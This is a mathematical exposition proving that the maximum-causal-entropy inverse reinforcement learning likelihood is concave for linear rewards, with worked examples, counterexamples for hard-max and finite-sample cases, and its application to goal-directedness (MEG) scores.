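# Concavity of the maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning likelihood and its use in goal-directedness scores

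## Rewards, soft-optimal policies and the goal-directedness score

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Maximum-entropy IRL treats the agent as noisily rational, so each candidate reward implies a probability for every action the agent might take. The method selects the reward under which the observed actions are most probable. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the expected log-likelihood is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Researchers have since used the same method to measure how far a system behaves as if it had a goal. For this purpose, the maximum value of the likelihood matters more than the weights that produce it.

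### Markov decision processes, policies and trajectories

The setting is a Markov decision process, which models an agent making a sequence of choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions A, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a horizon T, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and T is the number of steps. A reward that arrives t steps after the start is multiplied by γ^t. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

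A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. With a finite horizon it may also depend on the time step, because an agent with one move left can have reason to act differently from an agent with ten. Written without a subscript, π is the policy under study, and subscripts mark the model policies that try to predict it. A trajectory is one run through the process, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, with probability

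P(s₀) · Π_t π(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

Only the factors π(a_t | s_t) depend on the reward. The other factors describe the environment, so they cancel in the ratio of a trajectory's likelihoods under two reward hypotheses.

### Linear rewards and feature expectations

Features, written φ, are fixed numerical descriptions of a state or of a state-action pair, chosen before any fitting. For driving, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest features such as whether the car has just collided with another and whether it is in the middle lane. A linear reward has the form

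r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

where the weights w are the only unknowns. "Linear" refers to the weights and not to the state. A feature can be the square of a distance, or the output of an elaborate program, so long as nothing inside it is free to vary during the fit. For rewards that may depend on their parameters in any way, a neural network for instance, the symbol for the parameters is θ.

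A tabular reward, which has one free number per state, is also linear, with indicator features φ_i that equal 1 in state i and 0 elsewhere. Indicators that each cover several states need fewer parameters. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square blocks with one indicator each, so the reward had 64 weights instead of the 16,384 a tabular reward would need.

The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of each feature along a trajectory:

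μ(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ].

Because the reward is linear, the expected total reward of π is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected total reward for every choice of weights, even if they behave differently at individual steps.

### Which reward?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell stated the inverse problem for Markov decision processes and began by characterising the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, since all policies do equally well under it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces IRL as ill-posed, because infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour.

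Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. This guarantees similar performance whatever the expert's weights are, so the algorithm doesn't need to recover the true reward. But many policies can share the same feature expectations. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the distribution over behaviour with the highest entropy among all those that match the expert's feature expectations. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and it is 0 for a certain outcome and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for a fair coin. Choosing the highest entropy keeps the model from showing any preference that isn't needed to match the features. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with features such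 as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind.

In an environment with chance in it, the entropy of whole trajectories is the wrong quantity. It includes the randomness of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, as Gleave and Toyer point out. The remedy is causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's own choices, each given the state in which the agent makes it:

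H(π) = E_π[ −Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t | s_t) ].

When transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the two entropies agree.

### Soft value iteration

Maximising causal entropy while matching feature expectations leads to a definite form of policy. The weights w enter as prices, one for each feature that the model has to match, and the policy comes from a backward recursion known as soft value iteration:

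V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

π_w(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the soft Q-value, V is the soft value and π_w is the soft-optimal policy. The expectation E is over the next state s′. At the last step there is no next state, so Q(s, a) is w·φ(s, a), and the values for earlier steps are computed backward from there. Subtracting V from Q makes the action probabilities in each state sum to one.

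Soft value iteration differs from ordinary value iteration only in replacing the maximum over actions with a log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp is at least the maximum and exceeds it by at most log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). The soft-optimal policy takes a worse action less often the further its Q-value is below the best one. If two actions have Q-values 1 and 0, then V = log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31, and the policy takes the better action with probability 0.73. If the Q-values are 10 and 0, V exceeds 10 by less than 0.0001, and the policy almost never takes the worse action.

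V exceeds the plain expected reward because it also includes entropy. Kang shows that, among all ways of randomising over actions, the soft-optimal one maximises expected Q-value plus entropy, and that V is this maximum. In the first example, the expected Q-value is 0.73 and the entropy of the choice is 0.58, which add up to 1.31. Over a whole trajectory, π_w maximises expected reward plus causal entropy. Econometricians derive the same policy from an agent that always picks the best option, but whose value for each option is shifted before every choice by a private random shock from the Gumbel distribution. Kang proves that, with the right scaling of the shocks, the two models give identical behaviour, so we cannot distinguish an agent that randomises from one with private shocks, however many of its actions we record.

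The quantity to maximise over w is the expected log-likelihood,

L(w) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t log π_w(a_t | s_t) ],

the average log-probability that the soft-optimal policy gives to π's actions, taken over π's own behaviour under the true transition probabilities. The sample log-likelihood replaces that expectation with an average over a finite set of recorded trajectories. When γ is below 1 the discounted sum is no longer the logarithm of a proper probability, a point that Gleave and Toyer flag. Both worked examples below have γ = 1.

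### Concave functions and false peaks

A function f is concave if, for any two points u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

f(tu + (1 − t)v) ≥ t f(u) + (1 − t) f(v).

A concave function is shaped like a single rounded hill, where a straight line between any two points on the surface never passes above the ground. A landscape with two separate peaks is not concave, because a line between the summits passes above the valley.

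The same picture explains why hill-climbing on a concave function cannot stop at a false peak. Suppose the climber is at x and some other point z is higher. The straight string from x to z rises all the way, and the ground lies on or above it, so even the smallest step from x towards z gains height. *Optimality conditions and convexity* (Udell, 2025) proves the equivalent result for convex functions, which are concave functions turned upside down, and adds a practical corollary that any point with zero gradient is a global optimum. This can fail for functions that are neither concave nor convex. For example, x³ has zero slope at x = 0 but keeps rising beyond it.

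A concave function can have more than one maximiser, or none. It has many if it is flat at its maximum. The function −e^(−x) has none, because it keeps increasing towards 0 without reaching it.

### How well does any reward predict the policy?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) addresses to what extent a system looks like an optimiser at all, whereas IRL addresses which goal it is optimising. The criterion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. A goal-directedness score of this kind is the highest log-likelihood of the system's behaviour under any reward in a chosen family, minus its log-likelihood under uniformly random action.

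Their version is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and they define it first for a known utility function U, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. For each level of expected utility that some policy attains, they select the policy with the highest causal entropy at that level. The levels run from the worst possible performance to the best, so a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed. In a Markov decision process the selected policies are the soft-optimal policies π_β for the reward βU, where the rationality parameter β is any real number or one of the limits ±∞. At β = 0 the policy is uniform. Large positive values concentrate it on the best actions, large negative values on the worst. The score is

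MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

For a family of utility functions, MEG is the largest value of MEG_U(π) over all U in the family.

The maximum over β makes the MEG score independent of the units of U, since doubling U only halves the best β. It also gives a policy that minimises U as high a score as one that maximises it. The score is never negative, because β = 0 is always allowed, and it never exceeds log |A| per decision.

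Linear rewards simplify the definition because multiplying w by β gives another weight vector in the same family, so the search over w already includes the search over β. If every state offers the same number of actions, setting all the weights to zero gives the uniform policy. The score is then the maximum of L(w) minus L(0).

### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate MEG with a mouse at the centre of a grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or to the right with equal probability, and the mouse observes which. It then moves once, towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away with probability 0.2.

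Let the only feature equal 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. There is one decision and no future, so the Q-values are w for moving towards the cheese and 0 for moving away, and V = log(1 + e^w). The log-probabilities of the two moves are w − log(1 + e^w) and −log(1 + e^w). Weighting them by 0.8 and 0.2 gives

L(w) = 0.8w − log(1 + e^w).

*The special case of convex functions* (Farina, 2024) lists log(1 + e^x) among the standard convex functions. L is a straight line minus this function, so it is concave, and any local maximum is global. Its slope is 0.8 − e^w/(1 + e^w), the mouse's actual success rate minus the rate the model predicts. The slope is zero when e^w = 4, or w = log 4 ≈ 1.39, where the predicted rate is also 0.8. There L = 0.8 log 4 − log 5 ≈ −0.50. At w = 0, where the model is equivalent to a coin flip, L = −log 2 ≈ −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50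 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues assign a utility of +1 to cheese and −1 to no cheese. These utilities differ by 2, so the odds of success are e^(2β), which equals 4 at β = log 2. They therefore report β = log 2 for the same policy that has w = log 4 in this calculation.

They interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A score of 0.19 nats is modest evidence, because a typical move is about 1.2 times as probable if the mouse is seeking cheese as it is if the mouse moves at random. Over 20 such moves, the factor typically grows to about 47. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that avoids the cheese four times in five gets the same 0.19 as one that seeks it that often.

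The infallible mouse also shows why the score takes a maximum over β. With β fixed at 1, the ±1 utility predicts the mouse's moves with an average log-probability of −0.13, and doubling the utility raises this to −0.018. Changing the units of utility would therefore make the same mouse seem more goal-directed toward cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that any such score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system being modelled, and is not an objective property of the agent. In one of their cases, the cheese is removed from the grid, so every policy is equally optimal and scores 0, which is also the highest score available in that grid. This is a good reason not to treat a score of 0 as proof that the mouse does not want cheese. It is a weaker objection to MEG as MacDermott and colleagues describe it, because they present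 the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese.

Other researchers use "goal-directedness" for different measurements. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a set task with what it would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures how far an agent's moves in a gridworld are from the optimal policy. Neither measurement involves fitting a reward, so the shape of a likelihood doesn't affect them.

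### A two-step walk

A two-step walk on a line is the smallest example that shows how values pass back from later steps to earlier ones. The agent starts at position 0 and at each step chooses to move one place left (L) or right (R). The chosen move always succeeds. The policy being scored first steps right with probability 0.75. From +1 it steps right again with probability 14/15, and from −1 it always steps left.

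| Path | Positions | Probability under π | Probability under random steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR | 0, +1, +2 | 0.75 × 14/15 = 0.70 | 0.25 |
| RL | 0, +1, 0 | 0.75 × 1/15 = 0.05 | 0.25 |
| LL | 0, −1, −2 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LR | 0, −1, 0 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 |

A reward for the walk can depend on the position that a step leads to, in which case φ(s, a) is the feature of the position reached by taking action a in s. If the features are indicators of the three possible end points, −2, 0 and +2, the feature expectations of π are the probabilities of ending at each point, which are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70. Under π, the agent ends back at its starting point only if it goes right first.

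Random steps have an expected log-likelihood of −2 log 2 ≈ −1.39 on this behaviour. No model can predict a policy better than the policy itself does, and π gives its own actions an average log-probability of 0.70 log 0.70 + 0.05 log 0.05 + 0.25 log 0.25 ≈ −0.75. The score of this walk therefore lies between 0 and 0.64 nats for any family of rewards.

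## Why the log-likelihood is concave when the reward is linear

For the mouse, which makes a single decision, L(w) was a straight line minus the convex function log(1 + e^w). The same split holds for any number of decisions. When the reward is linear in the weights,

L(w) = w·μ(π) − E[V(s₀)],

where E[V(s₀)] is the soft value under the weights w, averaged over starting states. The term w·μ(π) is linear in w, and V(s₀) is convex in w, so L is concave. The proof consists of showing that V is convex and that the soft values of all later states drop out of L.

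### The soft value is convex in the weights

Linear functions are convex, and so are sums and averages of convex functions with non-negative coefficients. If a function h is convex and increasing in each argument, it is also convex in w whenever its inputs are convex functions of w. At the midpoint of two weight vectors, each input is at most the average of its values at the two vectors. Because h is increasing, its value at the midpoint is at most h of those averages, which is at most the average of h at the two vectors because h is convex. The same argument works at any other point between them.

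Log-sum-exp is both increasing and convex. Let q₁, …, q_n be its inputs and let p_i = exp(q_i) / Σ_j exp(q_j). Its derivative with respect to q_i is p_i, which is positive. If the inputs move together in a direction z, its second derivative is

Σ_i p_i z_i² − (Σ_i p_i z_i)².

This is the variance of a quantity that takes the value z_i with probability p_i, and a variance is never negative.

Soft value iteration starts at the last step, where Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) is linear in w. V at that step is a log-sum-exp of linear functions, so it is convex. If V is convex in w for every state at step t + 1, then Q at step t is also convex, because it is the linear function w·φ(s, a) plus an average of convex functions with non-negative weights. V at step t is a log-sum-exp of these Q-values, so it is convex too. Repeating the argument back to the start proves that V(s₀) is convex. With an infinite horizon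 and γ below 1, soft value iteration converges to a unique fixed point, as Gleave and Toyer note. If the iteration begins from V = 0, every iterate is convex in w, so the fixed point is convex because it is a limit of convex functions.

A shorter argument also shows that V(s₀) is convex in w. V(s₀) is the maximum, over all policies π′, of expected reward plus causal entropy starting from s₀. For a fixed π′, this sum is w·μ(π′) + H(π′), which is a linear function of w plus a constant. The maximum of any set of such functions is convex.

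### The later values cancel

The log-probability of one action is

log π_w(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = w·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

This expression need not be concave on its own, because E[V(s′)] is convex and enters with a plus sign. The two-step walk is an example. Suppose the only feature is "ends at +2", so that ending at +2 has reward w and every other ending has reward 0. Then V(+1) = log(1 + e^w), V(−1) = log 2 and V(0) = log(3 + e^w). The log-probability of a first step to the right is log(1 + e^w) − log(3 + e^w), which is convex for w below log √3 ≈ 0.55.

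Concavity appears only after adding up the whole trajectory. When transitions follow P, averaging E[V(s′)] over the state-action pairs that π visits at step t gives the average of V over the states that π visits at step t + 1. Therefore

L(w) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t w·φ(s_t, a_t) ] + E_π[ Σ_t ( γ^(t+1) V(s_{t+1}) − γ^t V(s_t) ) ].

The first expectation equals w·μ(π). In the second, the value of each state after the start appears twice with the same discount, once with a plus sign as the future value of the previous step and once with a minus sign as the normaliser of the current step. These terms cancel, and the value after the last step is zero, so the second expectation equals −E[V(s₀)].

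Gleave and Toyer carry out this cancellation for a finite horizon. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues do it for an infinite horizon in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022). In the infinite case, the leftover final term, γ^T E[V(s_T)], vanishes as T grows if the features are bounded.

The formula holds even if π is not optimal for any reward or depends on the whole history of the trajectory. The policy affects L only through its feature expectations, so two policies with the same starting states and feature expectations have the same likelihood at every w, and therefore the same goal-directedness score for that reward family.

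### The gradient and the Hessian

Differentiating log-sum-exp gives

∇V(s) = Σ_a π_w(a | s) ∇Q(s, a), with ∇Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[∇V(s′)].

Unrolling this recursion shows that ∇V(s) is the discounted feature total that the model policy expects to collect from s onwards. ∇Q(s, a) is the same total when the model begins with action a. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

∇L(w) = μ(π) − μ(π_w),

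the feature expectations of the real policy minus those of the model. If the model visits +2 too rarely, the weight on +2 should rise. At a maximum the two sets of feature expectations are equal. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, compute the gradient in two passes, which avoids listing every possible trajectory. A backward pass of soft value iteration produces the model policy, and a forward pass works out how often that policy visits each state and takes each action.

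The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, follows from one more differentiation. The derivative of π_w(a | s) is π_w(a | s) (∇Q(s, a) − ∇V(s)), so

∇²V(s) = Cov_a[∇Q(s, a)] + γ Σ_a π_w(a | s) E[∇²V(s′)],

where Cov_a is the covariance over actions drawn from π_w in state s. Unrolling again gives

∇²L(w) = −E_{π_w}[ Σ_t γ^t Cov_a[∇Q(s_t, a)] ].

The outer expectation is over trajectories of the model policy, with the same starting states as π. Along any direction u in weight space, the second derivative of L is minus a discounted sum of expected variances, so it is never positive. This formula proves concavity a second way and also gives the curvature of L. L curves most where the model policy spreads its probability over several actions that lead to very different feature totals.

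With deterministic transitions, a fixed starting state and γ = 1, the Hessian simplifies to minus the covariance matrix of the feature totals Σ_t φ(s_t, a_t) under the model policy. All the randomness in the totals then comes from the agent's choices, so the law of total variance splits the covariance into one term per choice.

The simpler form fails when transitions are random, because chance also adds variance to the feature totals. Consider an agent with only one action available in each state. Its feature totals may vary by chance, but its actions have probability 1 under every w, so L is always 0 and has no curvature. The simpler form also fails with discounting, because the covariance of discounted totals weights the contribution of step t by γ^(2t), while the Hessian weights it by γ^t.

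### Fitting one feature to the two-step walk

The policy being scored ends at +2 with probability 0.70, so its one feature expectation is 0.7. With V(0) = log(3 + e^w),

L(w) = 0.7w − log(3 + e^w).

The slope of L is 0.7 − e^w/(3 + e^w). It is zero when e^w = 7, so w = log 7 ≈ 1.946. At this w, L = 0.7 log 7 − log 10 ≈ −0.940. Random steps give L = −log 4 ≈ −1.386, and the score is the difference, 0.446 nats.

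Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature to choose each step, finds the maximum quickly. Starting from w = 0, it moves to 2.40, then 1.89, then 1.945.

The fitted model steps right from 0 with probability 0.8 and right again from +1 with probability 0.875. From −1 it picks either direction with equal probability, since neither can lead to +2. So it gives the path RR probability 0.70 and each of the other three paths 0.10. Under π those three have probabilities 0.05, 0.25 and 0. The feature has the same value on all three, so the model gives them equal probability for every w. As a result, the score is 0.446, whereas a perfect prediction of π would score 0.640.

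The walk is deterministic and undiscounted, so the curvature at the maximum is minus the variance of an event with probability 0.7, or −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21. The general formula gives the same variance by adding the contributions of the individual choices. At the first step, going right leads to +2 with probability 0.875 and going left never does, so the contribution is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.875² = 0.1225. Under the model, the walk reaches +1 with probability 0.8, so the choice there contributes 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.0875. The choice at −1 contributes nothing, so the total is 0.21.

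### What the proof assumes

The derivation uses four premises.

- The model policy is soft-optimal. The function that normalises the action probabilities in a state is then the same V that soft value iteration passes back to the step before, and the two copies cancel.
- The reward is linear in w. With a nonlinear reward, the term that replaces w·μ(π) can curve upward, and the Q-values at the last step need not be convex.
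- The transition probabilities and the discount factor are known and stay fixed during the fit. If γ were another unknown, it would multiply a V that also depends on w, and such a product need not be convex.
- The average over π's behaviour uses the same transition probabilities as soft value iteration. A finite set of recorded trajectories meets this condition only approximately when transitions are random.

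The assumption of known dynamics is easy to violate when several agents share an environment, because the dynamics each agent faces include the others' policies. Ziebart and colleagues consider games in which the researcher has to learn every agent's utility from the same recordings. They find that maximising the joint causal entropy is then non-convex unless the agents share one utility function. They therefore fit one agent at a time while holding the others fixed, and accept that the result may not be optimal.

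A very similar model does not satisfy the premise about the model policy. Many IRL methods give each action a probability proportional to exp Q*(s, a), where Q* is the ordinary Q-value. The agent in this model chooses noisily at the current step, but Q* is computed as if it will take the best action at every later step. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) studies maximum-likelihood fitting with this model. For a single decision, the model is the same as the soft-optimal one.

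Two decisions are enough to show how they differ. At the start, action L gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, while action R leads to a second choice between an option with reward θ and one with reward 0. The policy being scored takes R 90% of the time, and after R it takes the θ option 30% of the time. The reward is linear in θ, and the environment is deterministic.

With ordinary Q-values, R is worth m = max(θ, 0). The expected log-likelihood is

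0.9m − log(1 + e^m) + 0.27θ − 0.9 log(1 + e^θ).

| θ | Model probability of R | Model probability of the θ option after R | Expected log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.85 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −1.243 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.317 |
| 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −1.266 |

The log-likelihood has local maxima at θ = −0.85 and θ = 0.47, with a local minimum between them at θ = 0. Its slope is −0.18 just to the left of zero and +0.22 just to the right. The frequent choice of R suggests that R leads to something good, and so that θ is positive, while the rare choice of the θ option suggests that θ is negative. At θ = −0.85 the model predicts the second choice exactly but gives the options in the first equal probability. At θ = 0.47 it partly explains the first choice but predicts the second incorrectly.

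Hill-climbing from any positive θ ends at the lower peak. The log-likelihood there is 0.051 nats above that of uniformly random action, compared with 0.074 nats at the higher peak. A goal-directedness score computed from the lower peak would therefore be about 30% too low, and checking that the gradient is zero would not reveal the error.

The soft-optimal model assigns R the value log(1 + e^θ), which leads to

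L(θ) = 0.27θ − log(2 + e^θ).

This function is concave, with its only maximum at θ ≈ −0.30, where L ≈ −1.089. The soft-optimal model also fits better here, but for a reason specific to this example. Only going right leads to a further choice, so a soft-optimal agent goes right two times in three even when θ = 0.

With a hard maximum, the proof fails at the cancellation step. The value passed back is max Q*, but the normaliser is the log-sum-exp of Q*, so the two don't cancel. This leaves a convex term with a plus sign, which is 0.9 max(θ, 0) in the example. This term has a kink at θ = 0, where the best second action changes. The kink is consistent with the observation by Ratia and colleagues that the derivatives of Q* exist only almost everywhere.

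With the hard-maximum model, a gradient search therefore does not guarantee that the result is the best fit. The model can still be useful. In a gridworld and a sailing simulator, Ratia and colleagues found that maximum likelihood with this model gave better results than the two other IRL methods they tested.

The two models also make different predictions. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The model based on ordinary Q-values gives one half to the route that doesn't share a stretch and a quarter to each of the other two. On the Pittsburgh taxi data, routes had an average log-probability of −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the model based on ordinary Q-values, so a typical route was nearly three times as probable under the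 maximum-entropy model.

### From deterministic roads to random transitions

Ziebart and colleagues stated the result in 2008 for deterministic transitions only. Their model assigns probabilities directly to whole paths:

P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z(w),

where f is the feature total of the path and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all paths. The expected log-likelihood is w·μ(π) − log Z(w). Since log Z is a log-sum-exp of linear functions, the concavity takes one line to prove. They call this function "convex for deterministic MDPs", in the loose sense in which maximising a concave function counts as a convex problem. Gleave and Toyer show that in the deterministic case Z(w) = exp V(s₀), so the path model and the soft-optimal policy are the same model. On the walk, Z(w) is 3 + e^w.

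The restriction to deterministic transitions caused no problem in their application, a road network with over 300,000 road segments as states, because a driver's choice of turn determines the next segment. To save time, they also limited Z to a fixed class of reasonably good paths. The log-likelihood stays concave because Z is still a sum of exponentials, only over fewer paths.

For random transitions, they assumed that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and approximated the path distribution by multiplying exp(w·f) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path and normalising again. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the original argument heuristic and rigorously derive the same model. Among all distributions over paths that match the observed feature expectations, this model has the smallest Kullback–Leibler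 divergence from the distribution that the dynamics alone would induce.

The log-likelihood of this path model is still concave, because Z(w) is now a sum of exponentials with fixed positive weights, and the logarithm of such a sum is convex. But the model describes behaviour incorrectly. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with RiskyPath, which simplifies an example from Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can take a sure path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100.

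Without discounting, the path model gives the sure path a weight of e, the successful shortcut a weight of e/2 and the failed shortcut a weight of e^(−100)/2, which is almost zero. Once these weights are normalised, the model predicts that the agent takes the sure path with probability 2/3 and the shortcut with probability 1/3, and that the shortcut almost never fails. No real policy can produce this distribution, because the agent cannot choose how the gamble turns out. The soft-optimal policy averages over both outcomes before comparing the actions, so the shortcut is worth −49.5 and the agent takes it with probability about 10⁻²².

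Discounting makes the path model look even worse. The sure path takes one step longer, so its weight falls to e^γ. For γ below 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31, the path model favours the shortcut, although the shortcut's expected return is far lower. A researcher who used this model for a goal-directedness score could easily find the global maximum, but the score would measure how well a goal predicts an agent that can control the outcomes of chance events.

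The causal-entropy version of 2010 removed this defect. Ziebart and colleagues derived the soft recursion for random dynamics and the feature-difference gradient. They concluded that standard gradient methods converge to the maximum-likelihood weights because the problem is convex. They also proved that, when the dynamics are known, the resulting policy minimises the worst-case log-loss over all behaviour with the given feature expectations. A forecaster who knows only μ(π) therefore has a reason to use the soft-optimal policy even without believing that the agent is soft-optimal.

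A concave objective doesn't guarantee that gradient ascent will find the maximum if the software computes the wrong gradient. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model only approximate its feature expectations, and the original authors confirmed this. In Snoswell and colleagues' experiments, exact gradients improved the learned rewards.

### Likelihood and entropy as dual problems

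The fit has a mirror image, in which the unknown is a policy π′ instead of a weight vector: maximise causal entropy subject to μ(π′) = μ(π). With the weights as prices, the objective and the constraint combine into one expression, the Lagrangian

H(π′) + w·(μ(π′) − μ(π)).

For fixed multipliers w, the maximum of the Lagrangian over π′ is E[V(s₀)] − w·μ(π), which equals −L(w). This maximum is the dual function, and minimising it over w is the same as maximising the likelihood. A dual function is a maximum of functions that are linear in the multipliers, so it is convex whether or not the original problem is, and L is therefore concave.

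Zeng and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the two problems also have matching optimal values when the reward is linear, a property called strong duality. They draw the conclusion that any stationary point of the likelihood is a global optimum. The theorem as printed equates the maximum log-likelihood with the maximum entropy. Their own derivation gives the dual function as −L, so the equation should have a minus sign:

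max L(w) = −H(π_w) at the best w.

In the walk example, the fitted path probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.940, and the maximum of L is −0.940, which confirms the sign. The score of 0.446 is also the entropy of random steps, 1.386, minus 0.940, the highest entropy possible for a walk that ends at +2 with probability 0.7.

Strong duality requires conditions that concavity does not. Ziebart and colleagues require that the feature constraints be achievable and that the distribution have full support, meaning that every action has nonzero probability. Without full support, the best weights may not exist, but L is still concave.

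Ziebart and colleagues treat the entropy problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that it is not convex in general. The difference comes from their choice of variables. If the unknowns are the action probabilities at individual steps, the constraint is not linear in them, because on the walk the probability of ending at +2 is π′(R | 0) × π′(R | +1), a product of two unknowns. In the 2010 formulation, the unknown is the probability of the whole action sequence given the states, and the constraint is linear in it. The likelihood is concave in w with either choice of variables.

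The choice of variable also distinguishes this result from a similarly named one. In *Global Concavity and Optimization in a Class of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Feng, Khmelnitskaya and Nekipelov (2020) study econometric models of agents who choose repeatedly among a finite set of options and whose payoffs depend partly on information that only they observe. They prove that in an important class of these models the value function is globally concave in the policy, so simple policy-gradient methods converge to the optimal policy. Because their theorem holds the payoffs fixed, it can help with computing the best policy for a given reward, but it does not rule out false peaks when the reward is the unknown.

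## Finite samples and state weights that break concavity

When transitions are random, a finite set of recordings does not match the true transition probabilities exactly, so the soft values of later states no longer cancel. To value an action, the model uses E[V(s′)], which covers everything that could happen next. A recording contains only the state that did come next. For one recorded trajectory with feature total f = Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t),

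Σ_t γ^t log π_w(a_t | s_t) = w·f − V(s₀) + Σ_t γ^(t+1) ( E[V(s′) | s_t, a_t] − V(s_{t+1}) ).

The last sum is a luck term, which is positive when the transitions led to worse states than the agent's actions would reach on average. Its expectation is zero for every w, so it vanishes from L(w). It remains in a finite sample, and because it is a difference of convex functions, it can curve upward or downward. Gleave and Toyer point out that the term does not cancel in a finite sample, but they treat the cancellation as a reasonable approximation when the dataset is large.

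If transitions are deterministic, there is no luck term, and the sample log-likelihood is concave for any number of runs. Some papers state the result without this restriction. In *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) define a linear reward and general transition probabilities, then call the log-likelihood of a finite batch of demonstrations concave. This is correct for their Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where every move succeeds, but not in general, and 20% of the moves in one of their gridworld experiments are random.

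### Five runs with two peaks

A small example shows what can go wrong. An agent first chooses between L and R. L ends the run with reward 0. R leads to state A with probability 0.1 and to state A′ with probability 0.1, and otherwise ends the run with reward 0. In A the agent chooses between rewards θ and 0, and in A′ between −θ and 0. The reward is linear in θ, there is no discounting, and the model uses the true probabilities. L has soft Q-value 0, and R has soft Q-value

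g(θ) = 0.1 [ log(1 + e^θ) + log(1 + e^(−θ)) ].

Suppose that in five recorded runs the agent took L twice and R three times, and that all three R runs ended at once. This is not an unusual sample: three choices of R miss both A and A′ with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. The sample log-likelihood per run is

0.6g − log(1 + e^g).

| θ | Model probability of R | Sample log-likelihood per run | Expected log-likelihood |
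| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4.02 | 0.60 | −0.673 | −0.916 |
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.682 | −0.765 |
| 4.02 | 0.60 | −0.673 | −0.916 |

The sample log-likelihood has two maxima, at θ ≈ ±4.02, and a local minimum between them at θ = 0. The agent took R in 60% of the runs, more often than the model predicts at θ = 0. A large positive θ explains this by making A worth reaching, and a large negative θ explains it equally well by making A′ worth reaching. No run reached either state, so the sample contains no evidence about the sign of θ or against an extreme value.

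The last column of the table assumes a policy that takes R 60% of the time and picks evenly between the options in A and A′. More generally, let π take R with probability p, choose θ in A with probability a, and choose −θ in A′ with probability b. The choices in A and A′ contribute −pg to the expected log-likelihood, which cancels the +pg from the first choice and leaves

L(θ) = 0.1p(a − b)θ − log(1 + e^g).

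This is a linear function minus a convex one, so it is concave. When a = b, its maximum is at θ = 0, where the sample has its local minimum.

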